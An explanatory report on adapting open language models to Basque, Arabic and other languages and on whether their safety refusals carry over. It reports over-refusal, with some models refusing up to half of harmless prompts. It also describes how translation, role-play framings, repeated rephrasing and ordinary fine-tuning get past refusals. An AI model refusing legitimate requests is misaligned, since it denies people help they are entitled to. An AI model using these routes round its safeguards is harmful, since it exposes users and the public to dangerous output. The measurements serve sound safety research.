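Chinese teams had plenty of Chinese web text to draw on, and ChatGPT wrote Chinese well enough to supply millions of instructions. Both advantages are weaker for Basque. It ranks about 50th among the languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English. The Basque corpus that Sainz and colleagues used contains 4.3 million documents from news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. Chinese LLaMA Plus trained on more than eight times as many tokens as that corpus contains, and its training data was only a small part of the Chinese text available.

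Basque's word forms make the shortage of text worse. Basque adds endings where English uses separate words, so *etxe* is "house", *etxean* is "in the house" and *etxetik* is "from the house". Each form therefore appears less often than an English word would in the same amount of text.

Sainz and colleagues found no large set of good Basque instructions, whether written by people or generated automatically. Llama-eus, another Basque version of Llama 3.1, was trained on machine-translated instructions and preference pairs. But most translation systems learn from single sentences and have trouble with longer requests, such as one containing code where only the comments need translating.

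A strong open teacher model was also hard to find. Sainz and colleagues knew of no family of open models that wrote correct Basque. The commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it well, but the team avoided using them as teachers to find out what could be done with open models alone. This also made the experiment cleaner, because answers from a stronger model would have added knowledge unrelated to the training method.

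### The Basque experiment

Sainz and colleagues began with three 8B models. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, another was the same model after continued pretraining in Basque, and the last was Meta's chat model, Llama 3.1 Instruct. They had three sets of training data, each of which they could include or leave out:

- the Basque corpus;
- a million English instructions with answers, which they generated with Llama 3.1 Instruct;
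- the same kind of instructions translated into Basque by the Basque base model.

There were 3 × 2³ = 24 possible combinations. The researchers dropped those that would have retrained a model on data it had already seen, which left 18, including the unmodified chat model. Versions that used both Basque text and instructions were trained on them together instead of in separate stages.

The team tested these models on 27 benchmarks in Basque, English and Spanish. It also ran a public "arena" for 14 days, in which about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote prompts, saw answers from two models and voted on which was better. Voters judged content and language separately, because some models gave sensible answers in bad Basque. Some users voted carelessly to win prizes for activity, and the team found and banned them.

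The team used the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, to turn the 12,890 votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such arenas, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of comparisons, and one with a 300-point lead wins about 85 percent.

Basque text had by far the largest effect. Among models trained without Basque instructions, it raised benchmark accuracy by up to 12 points and arena scores by more than 300. More Basque text did little for the model that had already undergone continued pretraining, and sometimes made it worse.

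The language of the instructions mattered much less. The chat model with added training on Basque text had an average benchmark score of 62.3 percent with English instructions, 61.5 with Basque ones and 62.4 with both. Its arena scores were 1,038, 1,050 and 1,050, differences within the margin of error. BELLE's comparison of Chinese and English instructions had suggested the same, but it used ChatGPT as the judge.

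Leaving instructions out of the training data entirely lowered the adapted chat model's arena score by nearly 100 points. Its benchmark scores barely changed, so a team that looked only at benchmarks might have concluded that the instructions were unnecessary. Sainz and colleagues attribute the drop to the model forgetting some of its assistant behavior while training on plain Basque text.

Most surprisingly, Sainz and colleagues got better results starting from Meta's chat model than from its base model. With the base model, they found no significant difference between the usual order, language first and then instructions, and teaching both at once. Earlier work in English had found that instructions sampled from a chat model could turn its base model into an assistant about as good as the original, but this didn't hold for Basque. Meta's chat training evidently had benefits that training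 on a million of the chat model's sampled answers could not reproduce, which fits the gains from adding the chat vector in Chinese and Korean.

The next table shows Basque results for the chat models before and after training on Basque text and English instructions. All figures are percentages except the arena scores.

| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, adapted | Llama 70B | Llama 70B, adapted | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
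|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73.9 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Basque language | 34.1 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 |
| Local knowledge | 45.0 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| School maths | 45.6 | 54.0 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 85.2 |
| Average of nine tests | 50.8 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| Arena score | 722 | 1,038 | – | 1,141 | 1,188 | 1,153 |

The unadapted 70B model had a higher average score than the adapted 8B model. A developer who can afford to run the larger model may therefore gain more from its size than from adapting the smaller one, except in knowledge of the Basque Country and command of the language. The adapted 70B model, which was not trained on any Basque instructions, beat GPT-4o on local knowledge and matched both commercial models when voters judged only the quality of the Basque.

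The models' rankings on the Basque benchmarks correlated with the voters' rankings at above 0.80. The match was closest for tests originally written in Basque, which is another reason to be wary of translated exams. Average scores on the English and Spanish tests did not reliably predict the votes.

Improving the chat model's Basque made its English and Spanish somewhat worse. The version trained on Basque text and English instructions improved the most in Basque and declined the least in the other languages. Sainz and colleagues tested only one language and one model family, and they warn that the findings may not hold for languages with much less text than Basque.

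### Did Meta's refusals carry over to Basque?

None of the 17 new models had safety training beyond Meta's. To measure how much of that training's effect remained, Sainz and colleagues built a test in Basque and English that pairs clearly unsafe prompts with similar-looking harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each model answered unsafely. The adapted models were all trained on Basque text and English instructions.

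| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B base model, adapted | 44 | 20 |
| 8B chat model, adapted | 24 | 16 |
| 8B chat model, original | 8 | 4 |
| 70B chat model, adapted | 4 | 4 |
| 70B chat model, original | 20 | 8 |

Starting the adaptation from the chat model nearly halved unsafe answers in Basque. The original 8B model gave even fewer, but Sainz and colleagues explain that it understood Basque instructions poorly and gave incoherent answers, which counted as safe. This does not explain the results in English, which the original model understood well. The share of unsafe answers in English rose from 4 to 16 percent after adaptation.

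Sainz and colleagues conclude that much of the safety training transfers. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which would fit a test of 25 unsafe prompts, so the change in English could come from only three answers. The 70B model became safer in both languages, also by only a few answers. There were almost no false refusals, but this is weak evidence if the test had equally few harmless prompts.

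The starting model also affected bias. On a test with questions that invite stereotyped answers, the adapted 8B chat model answered 70.8 percent correctly in Basque, almost the same as before adaptation. The adapted base model answered 51.7 percent correctly.

### Training a multilingual model from scratch

A team can avoid Llama's vocabulary, data and licence by training its own model. Sainz and colleagues note that attempts to do this for a single low-resource language have struggled for lack of text. Multilingual models have done better, because a language with little text can benefit from what the model learns from other languages.

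Two European projects took this route. EuroLLM covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others, and its 9B model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025 with 8B and 70B parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of the data is not in English. Its training data has over 4,000 times as many tokens as the Basque corpus. Most university groups cannot afford a training run of that size, which the Swiss project carried out on public supercomputers.

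In return, the developers control everything that goes into the model and can let others inspect it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the Swiss consortium released its data and training code along with the weights, but none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's comparison came with the data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers need the training data to find out whether a model refuses in a given language because it was trained on refusals in that language, and Meta has not published Llama's.

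The drawback of training a model from scratch is that it becomes outdated. When a better base model appears, a team that adapts other people's models can switch by adapting the new one, while a team with its own model has to repeat the expensive pretraining. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from the national programme AI Singapore, began in 2023 with models trained from scratch. Later versions started from Llama 3, Google's Gemma and, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. AI Singapore offers the fourth generation on both Gemma and Qwen, so reports of a "move to Qwen" are slightly too strong.

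### From Llama to Qwen

By mid-2025, more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face were based on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek, according to the company's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. A year later, a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 models based on Qwen. This was 4.7 times the figure for Llama, which would therefore be about 32,000. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. The news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports that Qwen had passed 170,000 by Hugging Face's next report, at the end of November 2026.

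The exact growth rate is uncertain. Hugging Face says Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Those additions alone would account for the whole increase since mid-2025, so the two counts probably followed different rules. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims over 300,000 derivatives, but Alibaba's count may be looser. In mid-2025, Hugging Face found over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag, nearly twice as many as used Qwen as a base.

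Derivatives also include much more than language adaptations. Many are compressed copies or conversions to another file format, and most have hardly any users. Hugging Face found that 85.6 percent of all models on its site have had fewer than 200 downloads, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news site. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows Qwen's share growing throughout 2025 even after filtering out derivatives with five downloads or fewer.

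Downloads follow a similar pattern. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the Hugging Face figures, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models.

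None of these sources breaks the numbers down by language, so they cannot show how many teams adapting a model to languages such as Greek or Hindi have switched from Llama to Qwen. Qwen appeals to such teams because Alibaba releases it in many sizes and updates it often, while Meta has released no new Llama since April 2025.

### Humain's Arabic model

The largest known adaptation of a Chinese model to another language is humain-m3, announced on 3 September 2026 by Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It is based on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to a Humain statement carried by GDN Online, humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters and was further trained on more than a trillion tokens of text originally in Arabic. That Arabic text is nearly 300 times the size of the Basque corpus.

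Wallstreetcn reports that Arabic training raised MiniMax-M3's average score on seven public Arabic tests from about 80.3 percent to 89.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored 87.3 percent. The project took three months from the release of M3.

Humain commissioned the model from MiniMax, which had made the base model and also helped adapt it. Meta, by contrast, had no part in the Chinese versions of Llama. Few other teams could repeat the project at this scale. Models with over 100 billion parameters account for only 1 percent of Hugging Face downloads for which the model's size is known, and most language adaptations still use models that fit on one or two graphics cards.

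Export controls give governments another reason to want model weights they can keep. Wallstreetcn cites Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which became unavailable for almost three weeks in the summer of 2026 after an American export-control order. It also cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. The number of projects training an open-weight model on local data had more than doubled since the end of 2024.

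Saudi Arabia has not committed to Chinese models, which raise their own security worries. Humain also develops the ALLaM family, and ten days before the launch of humain-m3 it agreed with Mistral to develop and localise other models. The kingdom is also pursuing major partnerships with American technology companies, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026).

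Humain gave researchers and developers preview access to humain-m3 before finishing the model's safety training. The company planned to publish the weights in October 2026, after completing that training.

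## Do refusals learned in English hold in other languages?

Refusals learned in English hold in other languages for some models but not others. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that chat models answered harmful requests much more often when the requests were translated, especially into low-resource languages. A far larger test from October 2026 showed that translation makes some open models less safe and hardly affects others. Llama 3.3 70B is safer on average after translation, partly because it refuses more requests of all kinds outside English.

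### The early finding

The best-known figures come from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023). GPT-4 answered up to 79 percent of their harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15 percent in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). In 2024, Deng and colleagues reported that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

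In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the weakness comes from pretraining or alignment training. Safety training in different languages made models safer in high-resource languages but helped very little in low-resource ones, so they identified pretraining as the bottleneck. Apparently, a model pretrained on little text in a language learns little from safety examples in it. Lemofouet and colleagues add that the models Shen's team tested also followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, so some of their answers were probably useless as well as unsafe.

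If limited pretraining data weakens refusals outside English, refusals should hold better in Chinese than in Yoruba, and better in newer models trained on more multilingual data than in models from 2023.

### How MSafeTemp works

Testing refusals in 60 languages requires harmful requests in each language, but safety-trained models tend to refuse to translate them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided this problem with templates. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they had Google's Gemma 4 31B replace the few words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks. The model then translated the now harmless sentence and filled the blanks in the new language.

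One English request, for example, asks for a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate. The template keeps the sentence but leaves blanks for the group, the activity and the victim. Each template can produce three kinds of prompt:

- Translated prompts fill the blanks with general terms. One German version has local football fans harassing a referee.
- Localized prompts use names from the local culture. The German one calls on a real far-right movement to harass naturalized citizens, using a slur for them.
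- Harmless prompts keep the wording but fill the blanks with innocent terms, to measure over-refusal.

The local names come from a "cultural card" that Gemma wrote for each language, listing groups, events, institutions and contested ideas. Only about 27 percent of templates had a blank that such a name could sensibly fill, so the localized set is much smaller.

MSafeTemp has two test sets. The first starts from 200 direct requests in HarmBench, an English safety test, and has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. The second starts from 500 requests in WildGuardMix and covers 44 languages. Nearly all of these are adversarial, meaning they hide the harmful request inside a role play or another pretext. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged all the answers.

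### Which models become less safe after translation?

This table shows the results for direct requests. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of harmful prompts each model answered unsafely, and the last gives the percentage of harmless prompts it refused. "English variants" are prompts made from the templates without translation, so they are a fairer comparison than the 200 originals.

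| Model | English originals | English variants | Translated | Localized | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
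| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

Olmo shows the pattern of the early studies most clearly. It gave no unsafe answers to the 200 requests in English, but it answered 13.7 percent of the translated prompts unsafely. The rate was 2.4 percent in French and 3.0 percent in Chinese, but 24.4 percent in Greek and 25.8 percent in Albanian.

Llama 3.3 70B shows the opposite pattern, with fewer unsafe answers after translation than in English. The fall from 13.0 to 5.3 percent overstates the difference, since 13.0 percent is only 26 answers out of 200. With the English variants, the fall is from 8.0 to 5.3 percent. On the adversarial set, the rate falls from 11.9 percent in English to 5.6 percent after translation.

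Size doesn't explain these differences. Apertus 70B does worse than Apertus 8B on translated prompts, although it does better in English. Results also differ between the two Llama models. On direct requests, the smaller and slightly older one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave unsafe answers 9.9 percent of the time in English and 15.9 percent of the time on average across all 60 languages.

### Why harmless requests matter

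A model that refused every request would give no unsafe answers, but it would be useless. GPT-OSS 20B comes closest to this. Its unsafe rate is below 1 percent, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless direct prompts and 45 percent of the harmless adversarial ones. Qwen3.5 27B's unsafe rate is just as low, and it refused only 3.5 percent of the harmless direct prompts, so a model can avoid unsafe answers without refusing many harmless direct requests. It still refused 17 percent of the harmless adversarial prompts.

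The responses to harmless prompts change how to interpret the overall result for Llama 3.3 70B. The next table shows percentages for translated prompts in a few languages.

| Language | Direct: unsafe answers | Direct: harmless refused | Adversarial: unsafe answers | Adversarial: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 5.0 | 2.3 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 14.5 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
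| Yoruba | 16.0 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 0.5 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 26.4 |
| Dutch | 0.4 | 27.8 | 1.2 | 50.2 |

In Dutch, Llama gave almost no unsafe answers, but it also refused half of the harmless prompts in the adversarial set. In English, it rarely refused harmless prompts but was much easier to misuse. The model seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests about as imperfectly in both languages, but to refuse much more readily in Dutch. Meta worked to reduce false refusals in its later models, which could explain the gap if it did so mostly in English. Nobody has tested this explanation.

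Some evidence suggests that Meta's official support for a language helps. In the seven supported languages besides English, Llama's unsafe rate on direct requests averaged 2.6 percent, half the rate for all translated prompts. It refused harmless prompts about as often in these languages as elsewhere (7.4 percent against 7.7), so the lower unsafe rate did not come just from refusing more. On adversarial prompts, the advantage was smaller and came with more refusals of harmless prompts.

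The amount of text available in a language is only part of the explanation, since Llama did about as badly in Japanese, which has plenty, as in Yoruba. The old pattern of models being less safe in languages with less text is easier to see in Apertus 1.5 8B. On average, 1.9 percent of its answers to translated prompts were unsafe, but the rate was 11.1 percent in Hausa and 15.5 percent in Yoruba. It refused a quarter of harmless prompts overall, but only 3.1 percent in Yoruba and none in Hausa, and it rarely refused harmful prompts in those two languages either.

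### Results in Chinese

The appendix to Neuwinger and colleagues' paper gives results for each language. This table compares Chinese with the English variants, again in percent. The harmless prompts are those for direct requests.

| Model | Direct, English | Direct, Chinese | Adversarial, English | Adversarial, Chinese | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
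| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 37.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 20.9 | 12.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 5.1 |

When the request is direct, most of these models are nearly as safe in Chinese as in English, or safer. But with adversarial prompts, Gemma's unsafe rate is four times as high in Chinese as in English, and higher than in any of the other 43 languages. Both Apertus models have unsafe rates more than twice as high in Chinese as in English. A developer who tests a Chinese model only with direct requests would miss this weakness.

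Llama 3.3 70B behaves in Chinese much as it does in English. It rarely refuses harmless prompts, and it gives unsafe answers to about 12 percent of adversarial ones. Meta says it has not tuned Llama 3 for safety outside the languages it officially supports, which don't include Chinese, so most of the model's refusals in Chinese presumably carried over from training in other languages. The similarity to English doesn't make the model safe in Chinese, where its rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts is its second highest, after Japanese.

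Qwen, the only Chinese-made model in the table, shows no clear pattern of extra caution in Chinese. It refused harmless direct prompts most often in Chinese (8.8 percent), but in the adversarial set its refusal rate was lowest in Chinese (12.1 percent).

These figures cover the general harms in the English source tests, such as cybercrime, fraud and harassment. Benchmarks written for Chinese also test topics that Chinese regulators care about, and a model could score quite differently on those.

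### What local names add

On direct requests, most models, including Llama, had lower unsafe rates with the localized prompts, although one might expect a model to miss harm more often when a request names a local group it knows little about. In Chinese, Llama's rate fell from 5.0 to 0.5 percent. Two models did worse with the localized prompts: Apertus 8B and Olmo 3 7B, a smaller version of the Olmo model in the tables. Olmo 3 7B's rate rose from 21.9 to 27.3 percent.

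Localizing a prompt also changed its wording, since Gemma could rephrase the sentence around the new name. To isolate the effect of the names, Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test in twelve languages with the wording held fixed. Local names made little difference to how often the models gave unsafe answers. For Apertus 8B, 11.2 percent of answers were unsafe with general terms and 13.1 percent with local names. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the shares were 14.0 and 13.3 percent.

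Localized prompts do change which requests a model fails to refuse. The failures under localized and general prompts overlapped by only 40 to 45 percent. Olmo 3 7B, for example, refused all five general versions of the German harassment request but complied with the localized one. A test that uses only translated prompts can therefore get the overall failure rate about right and still miss many specific failures.

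### How reliable are the rates?

Neuwinger and colleagues checked their model judge against other judges on 5,000 answers from versions of Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. A second judge agreed with it closely on refusals of harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, two alternative judges agreed with it on only 71 and 74 percent of the answers, mostly because the main judge is stricter, also counting partial or ambiguous help as unsafe. The exact percentage of answers counted as unsafe therefore depends heavily on the judge.

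Comparisons between rates are more reliable. Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate on direct requests was 5.7 points higher after translation than in English under the main judge, and 8.8 and 10.5 points higher under the other two. For Apertus 8B, there was a small gap in the opposite direction under one of those other two judges. The main judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-OSS 20B, so that model's good safety scores deserve some extra caution.

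In a small human check, safety specialists submitted fifteen sets of ratings, each covering 40 prompts, across eleven languages. They found the prompts natural and culturally plausible, and agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones. Some "harmless" prompts were fictional or toned-down versions that still seemed harmful to them. The over-refusal figures are therefore probably too high, because a model may be right to refuse such prompts.

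Chinese was the only non-European language in the human check, and its one rater agreed with 31 of the 40 labels. No speaker of an African or South Asian language took part, though machine translation is most likely to go wrong in these languages.

Another problem is that the answers kept in the adversarial test are not a random sample, because the team left out those that were empty or stuck in a loop. This removed about 15 percent of the answers from each of the two older Apertus models, including most of Apertus 70B's answers in Amharic.

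Testing a single phrasing of a request also shows little about what a persistent user could get. Llama 3.3 70B gave an unsafe answer for 5.2 percent of direct templates when only the first version of each was counted, and for 15.5 percent when up to five versions were counted. Each of the 200 original requests had about 870 versions across all languages, and Llama gave an unsafe answer to at least one version of every request. Qwen did so for 42.5 percent of the requests.

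### Can training on refusals in many languages help?

Neuwinger and colleagues also used templates from the WildGuardMix collection as training data in 44 languages. They trained several models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a mix of ordinary instructions, harmful prompts paired with refusals, and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The training and test prompts came from different original requests.

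They followed this with DPO on answers sampled from the tuned model itself. In each pair, the preferred answer was a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a helpful answer if it was harmless. The tuned model almost never gave an unsafe answer to use as the bad example, so 91 percent of the pairs in the set they built for Apertus had harmless prompts, and DPO mostly corrected over-refusal.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
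|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, direct | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe answers, adversarial | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Harmless refused, direct | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Harmless refused, adversarial | 7.4 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Refused on OR-Bench | 4.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.0 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

After DPO, unsafe answers to direct requests fell from 15.9 to 2.0 percent, while refusals of MSafeTemp's harmless direct prompts rose only slightly. In Chinese, both rates fell, with unsafe answers dropping from 8.7 to 0.9 percent and refusals of harmless prompts from 10.8 to 3.1 percent.

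Results were less favourable on OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal, where refusals rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent. Some of these refusals may be correct, because the team's judge rated about 20 percent of the prompts harmful. But the model was trained on harmless prompts made the same way as those in MSafeTemp's own test, so its good results on that test are weak evidence of how it handles other kinds of harmless requests.

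The training also made the model less capable, lowering its MMLU score by 8.4 points and its GSM8K score by 15.5. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of their ordinary instruction data and the strength of the fine-tuning, rather than the refusals. One result gives this some support. When they trained the Llama 3.1 base model on the safety data alone, without DPO, neither score fell. But a base model has less chat training to lose, and the Apertus base model's scores did fall on both tests. Training the chat model on only the ordinary instructions would separate the two causes better. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses this recipe should expect a safer model that is noticeably worse at maths.

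The clearest success is in languages absent from the training data. Llama's unsafe rate fell from 16.0 to 2.1 percent in 16 such languages, nearly the same as the fall from 16.0 to 2.0 percent in the 43 languages other than English that were in the data. The rate fell from 26.9 to 6.4 percent in Zulu, one of the 16, and from 20.4 to 2.4 percent in Yoruba, which was in the training data. This is much better than the 2024 results of Shen and colleagues would suggest. The bottleneck they found may have weakened as developers put more languages into pretraining, though the two studies used different models and data.

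### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in English depend largely on a single direction in that space. To find it, a researcher averages the points for a set of harmful prompts and subtracts the average for harmless ones:

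$$r = \mu(\text{harmful prompts}) - \mu(\text{harmless prompts})$$

The further a prompt's point lies along $r$, the more likely the model is to refuse. Wang and colleagues claimed in 2025 that languages share this direction, so one found with English prompts also controls refusals in other languages. If so, a missing refusal mechanism would not explain failures to refuse in those languages. Two papers from August 2026 complicate this claim.

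### Do low-resource prompts reach it?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts and also wrote localized versions. For each language, the researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, $r_\ell$, and measured how much of the English direction it contains:

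$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

Suppose each point had only two numbers, with an English direction of (2, 0) and a Twi difference of (0.2, 1.5). The retained share would be 0.4 divided by 4, or 10 percent. Harmful and harmless Twi prompts would still differ inside the model, but mostly in a way unrelated to the English direction. A negative share means harmful prompts move the model slightly away from refusing.

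The table shows the retained share for literal translations in the 16th layer, in percent.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Every share is below 10 percent except the one for Swahili in Llama. The models separated harmful from harmless prompts well in English, so the English direction is not the problem. Localized prompts gave similar results, such as 27.7 percent for Swahili in Llama. This fits the finding from MSafeTemp that local names have little effect on the overall rate.

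Oppong and colleagues conclude that current multilingual safety alignment is superficial, but this goes further than their evidence because they measured the models' internal states, not their answers. MSafeTemp allows a rough check. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 8.7 percent of translated direct requests in Hausa, 15.3 percent in Amharic and 16.8 percent in Swahili. If the retained share predicted refusals, Swahili should have been by far the safest of the three, but it was the least safe. The low rate in Hausa might partly reflect answers too garbled to be harmful, but the retained share still looks like a poor guide to how a model will respond.

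The comparison also includes no well-resourced language other than English. Without a figure for Chinese or German, a low share could be a general feature of prompts outside English rather than a sign of weak safety.

### Is safety tied to language?

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages, including Chinese. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state down into a few "features", each with its own direction, from a large learned list. For every layer and language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the prompt's language.

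In Llama and Qwen, the safety features pointed in directions similar to those of the language features. This overlap was strongest in the late layers, where the safety signals were also strongest. In Gemma, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. Switching safety features off changed the share of harmful answers, but it also changed the language of some answers, in some cases to another language entirely.

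This may help explain why the chat vector that Huang and colleagues tested often made Chinese models refuse in English, and why halving it weakened both the refusals and the tendency to answer in English. If a model stores "refuse" and "answer in English" in overlapping directions, it is hard to transfer one without the other. The evidence comes from a different generation of Llama, so the link is plausible but unproven.

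### Can these findings be reconciled?

The two findings are mostly compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues changed the direction inside the model and measured the effect on refusals. Oppong and colleagues measured how far harmful prompts move the model's internal state along that direction. One direction could control refusals in every language even if harmful prompts in Hausa barely activate it. The claim that languages share the direction was also limited to those in which models already refuse fairly reliably, which probably don't include Twi.

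The overlap with language is also compatible with a shared direction, since a direction that works across languages could still carry some information about which language to answer in. How much it carries seems to depend on the model, so "universal" is too strong. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that languages share safety features to some degree, mostly in the middle layers, and that English shares the least of the eight languages studied.

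The results fit a safety mechanism that languages share, and that English safety training activates unevenly, better than they fit separate safety representations for low-resource languages. Separate representations would make it hard to explain why Llama became much safer in Zulu without any Zulu training examples. Training on Swahili, a related Bantu language, may have helped, but the improvement was about as large across all 16 languages left out of training, including Basque, which has no known relatives.

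A direct test would measure both the retained share and the actual answers of the same model in Chinese and Hausa. Llama 3.1 8B gives unsafe answers to direct requests about as often in Chinese (8.7 percent) as in English (9.9 percent). If its retained share in Chinese were also below 10 percent, the low figures for African languages would be weak evidence about safety.

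## Does training on a new language weaken safety training, and can it be repaired?

Further training in a new language can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful, but the size of the loss varies widely. In a test of three Kazakh versions of Llama, one gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers in Kazakh as Meta's original, while the other two gave about as many as the original. Several methods can copy refusals from English into other languages, and some work well on Meta's own chat models, but there is much less evidence that they work on models already adapted to a new language.

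### Base models and chat models start differently

An adaptation of a base model has no safety training to lose, so if it answers dangerous requests, it needs safety training from scratch. An adaptation of a chat model starts with the refusals Meta trained into it and may only need some of them restored.

In the Basque experiment, the adapted 8B chat model was safer than the adapted base model but less safe in English than Meta's original, though the test was probably very small.

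### Why harmless data can erode refusals

Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same effect in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both answered more harmful requests after training on school maths, sentence classification or programming.

The instruction-tuning loss helps explain this. Nearly every request in an ordinary dataset is followed by a helpful answer, so training makes the model more likely to answer. The data contain few or no requests that the model should refuse, so the loss does not penalise it for refusing less often. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes the damage to this shift from restraint towards ordinary answering, rather than to the subject of the instructions.

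Learning a new language may itself weaken a model's safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which harmless training on new languages, including artificial ones, made models less safe. They suggest that learning to process a new language can interfere with what the model has learned about refusing harmful requests.

How well a model's safety survives further training also depends on when the developer added it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models trained on safety data during pretraining with models that received it only during instruction tuning. At first, all of them rarely answered harmful requests. After further training on school maths, the models with safety data in their pretraining became only marginally less safe, while the safety of the others declined much more. A team adapting Llama can't add safety data at that stage, because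 Meta has already done the pretraining.

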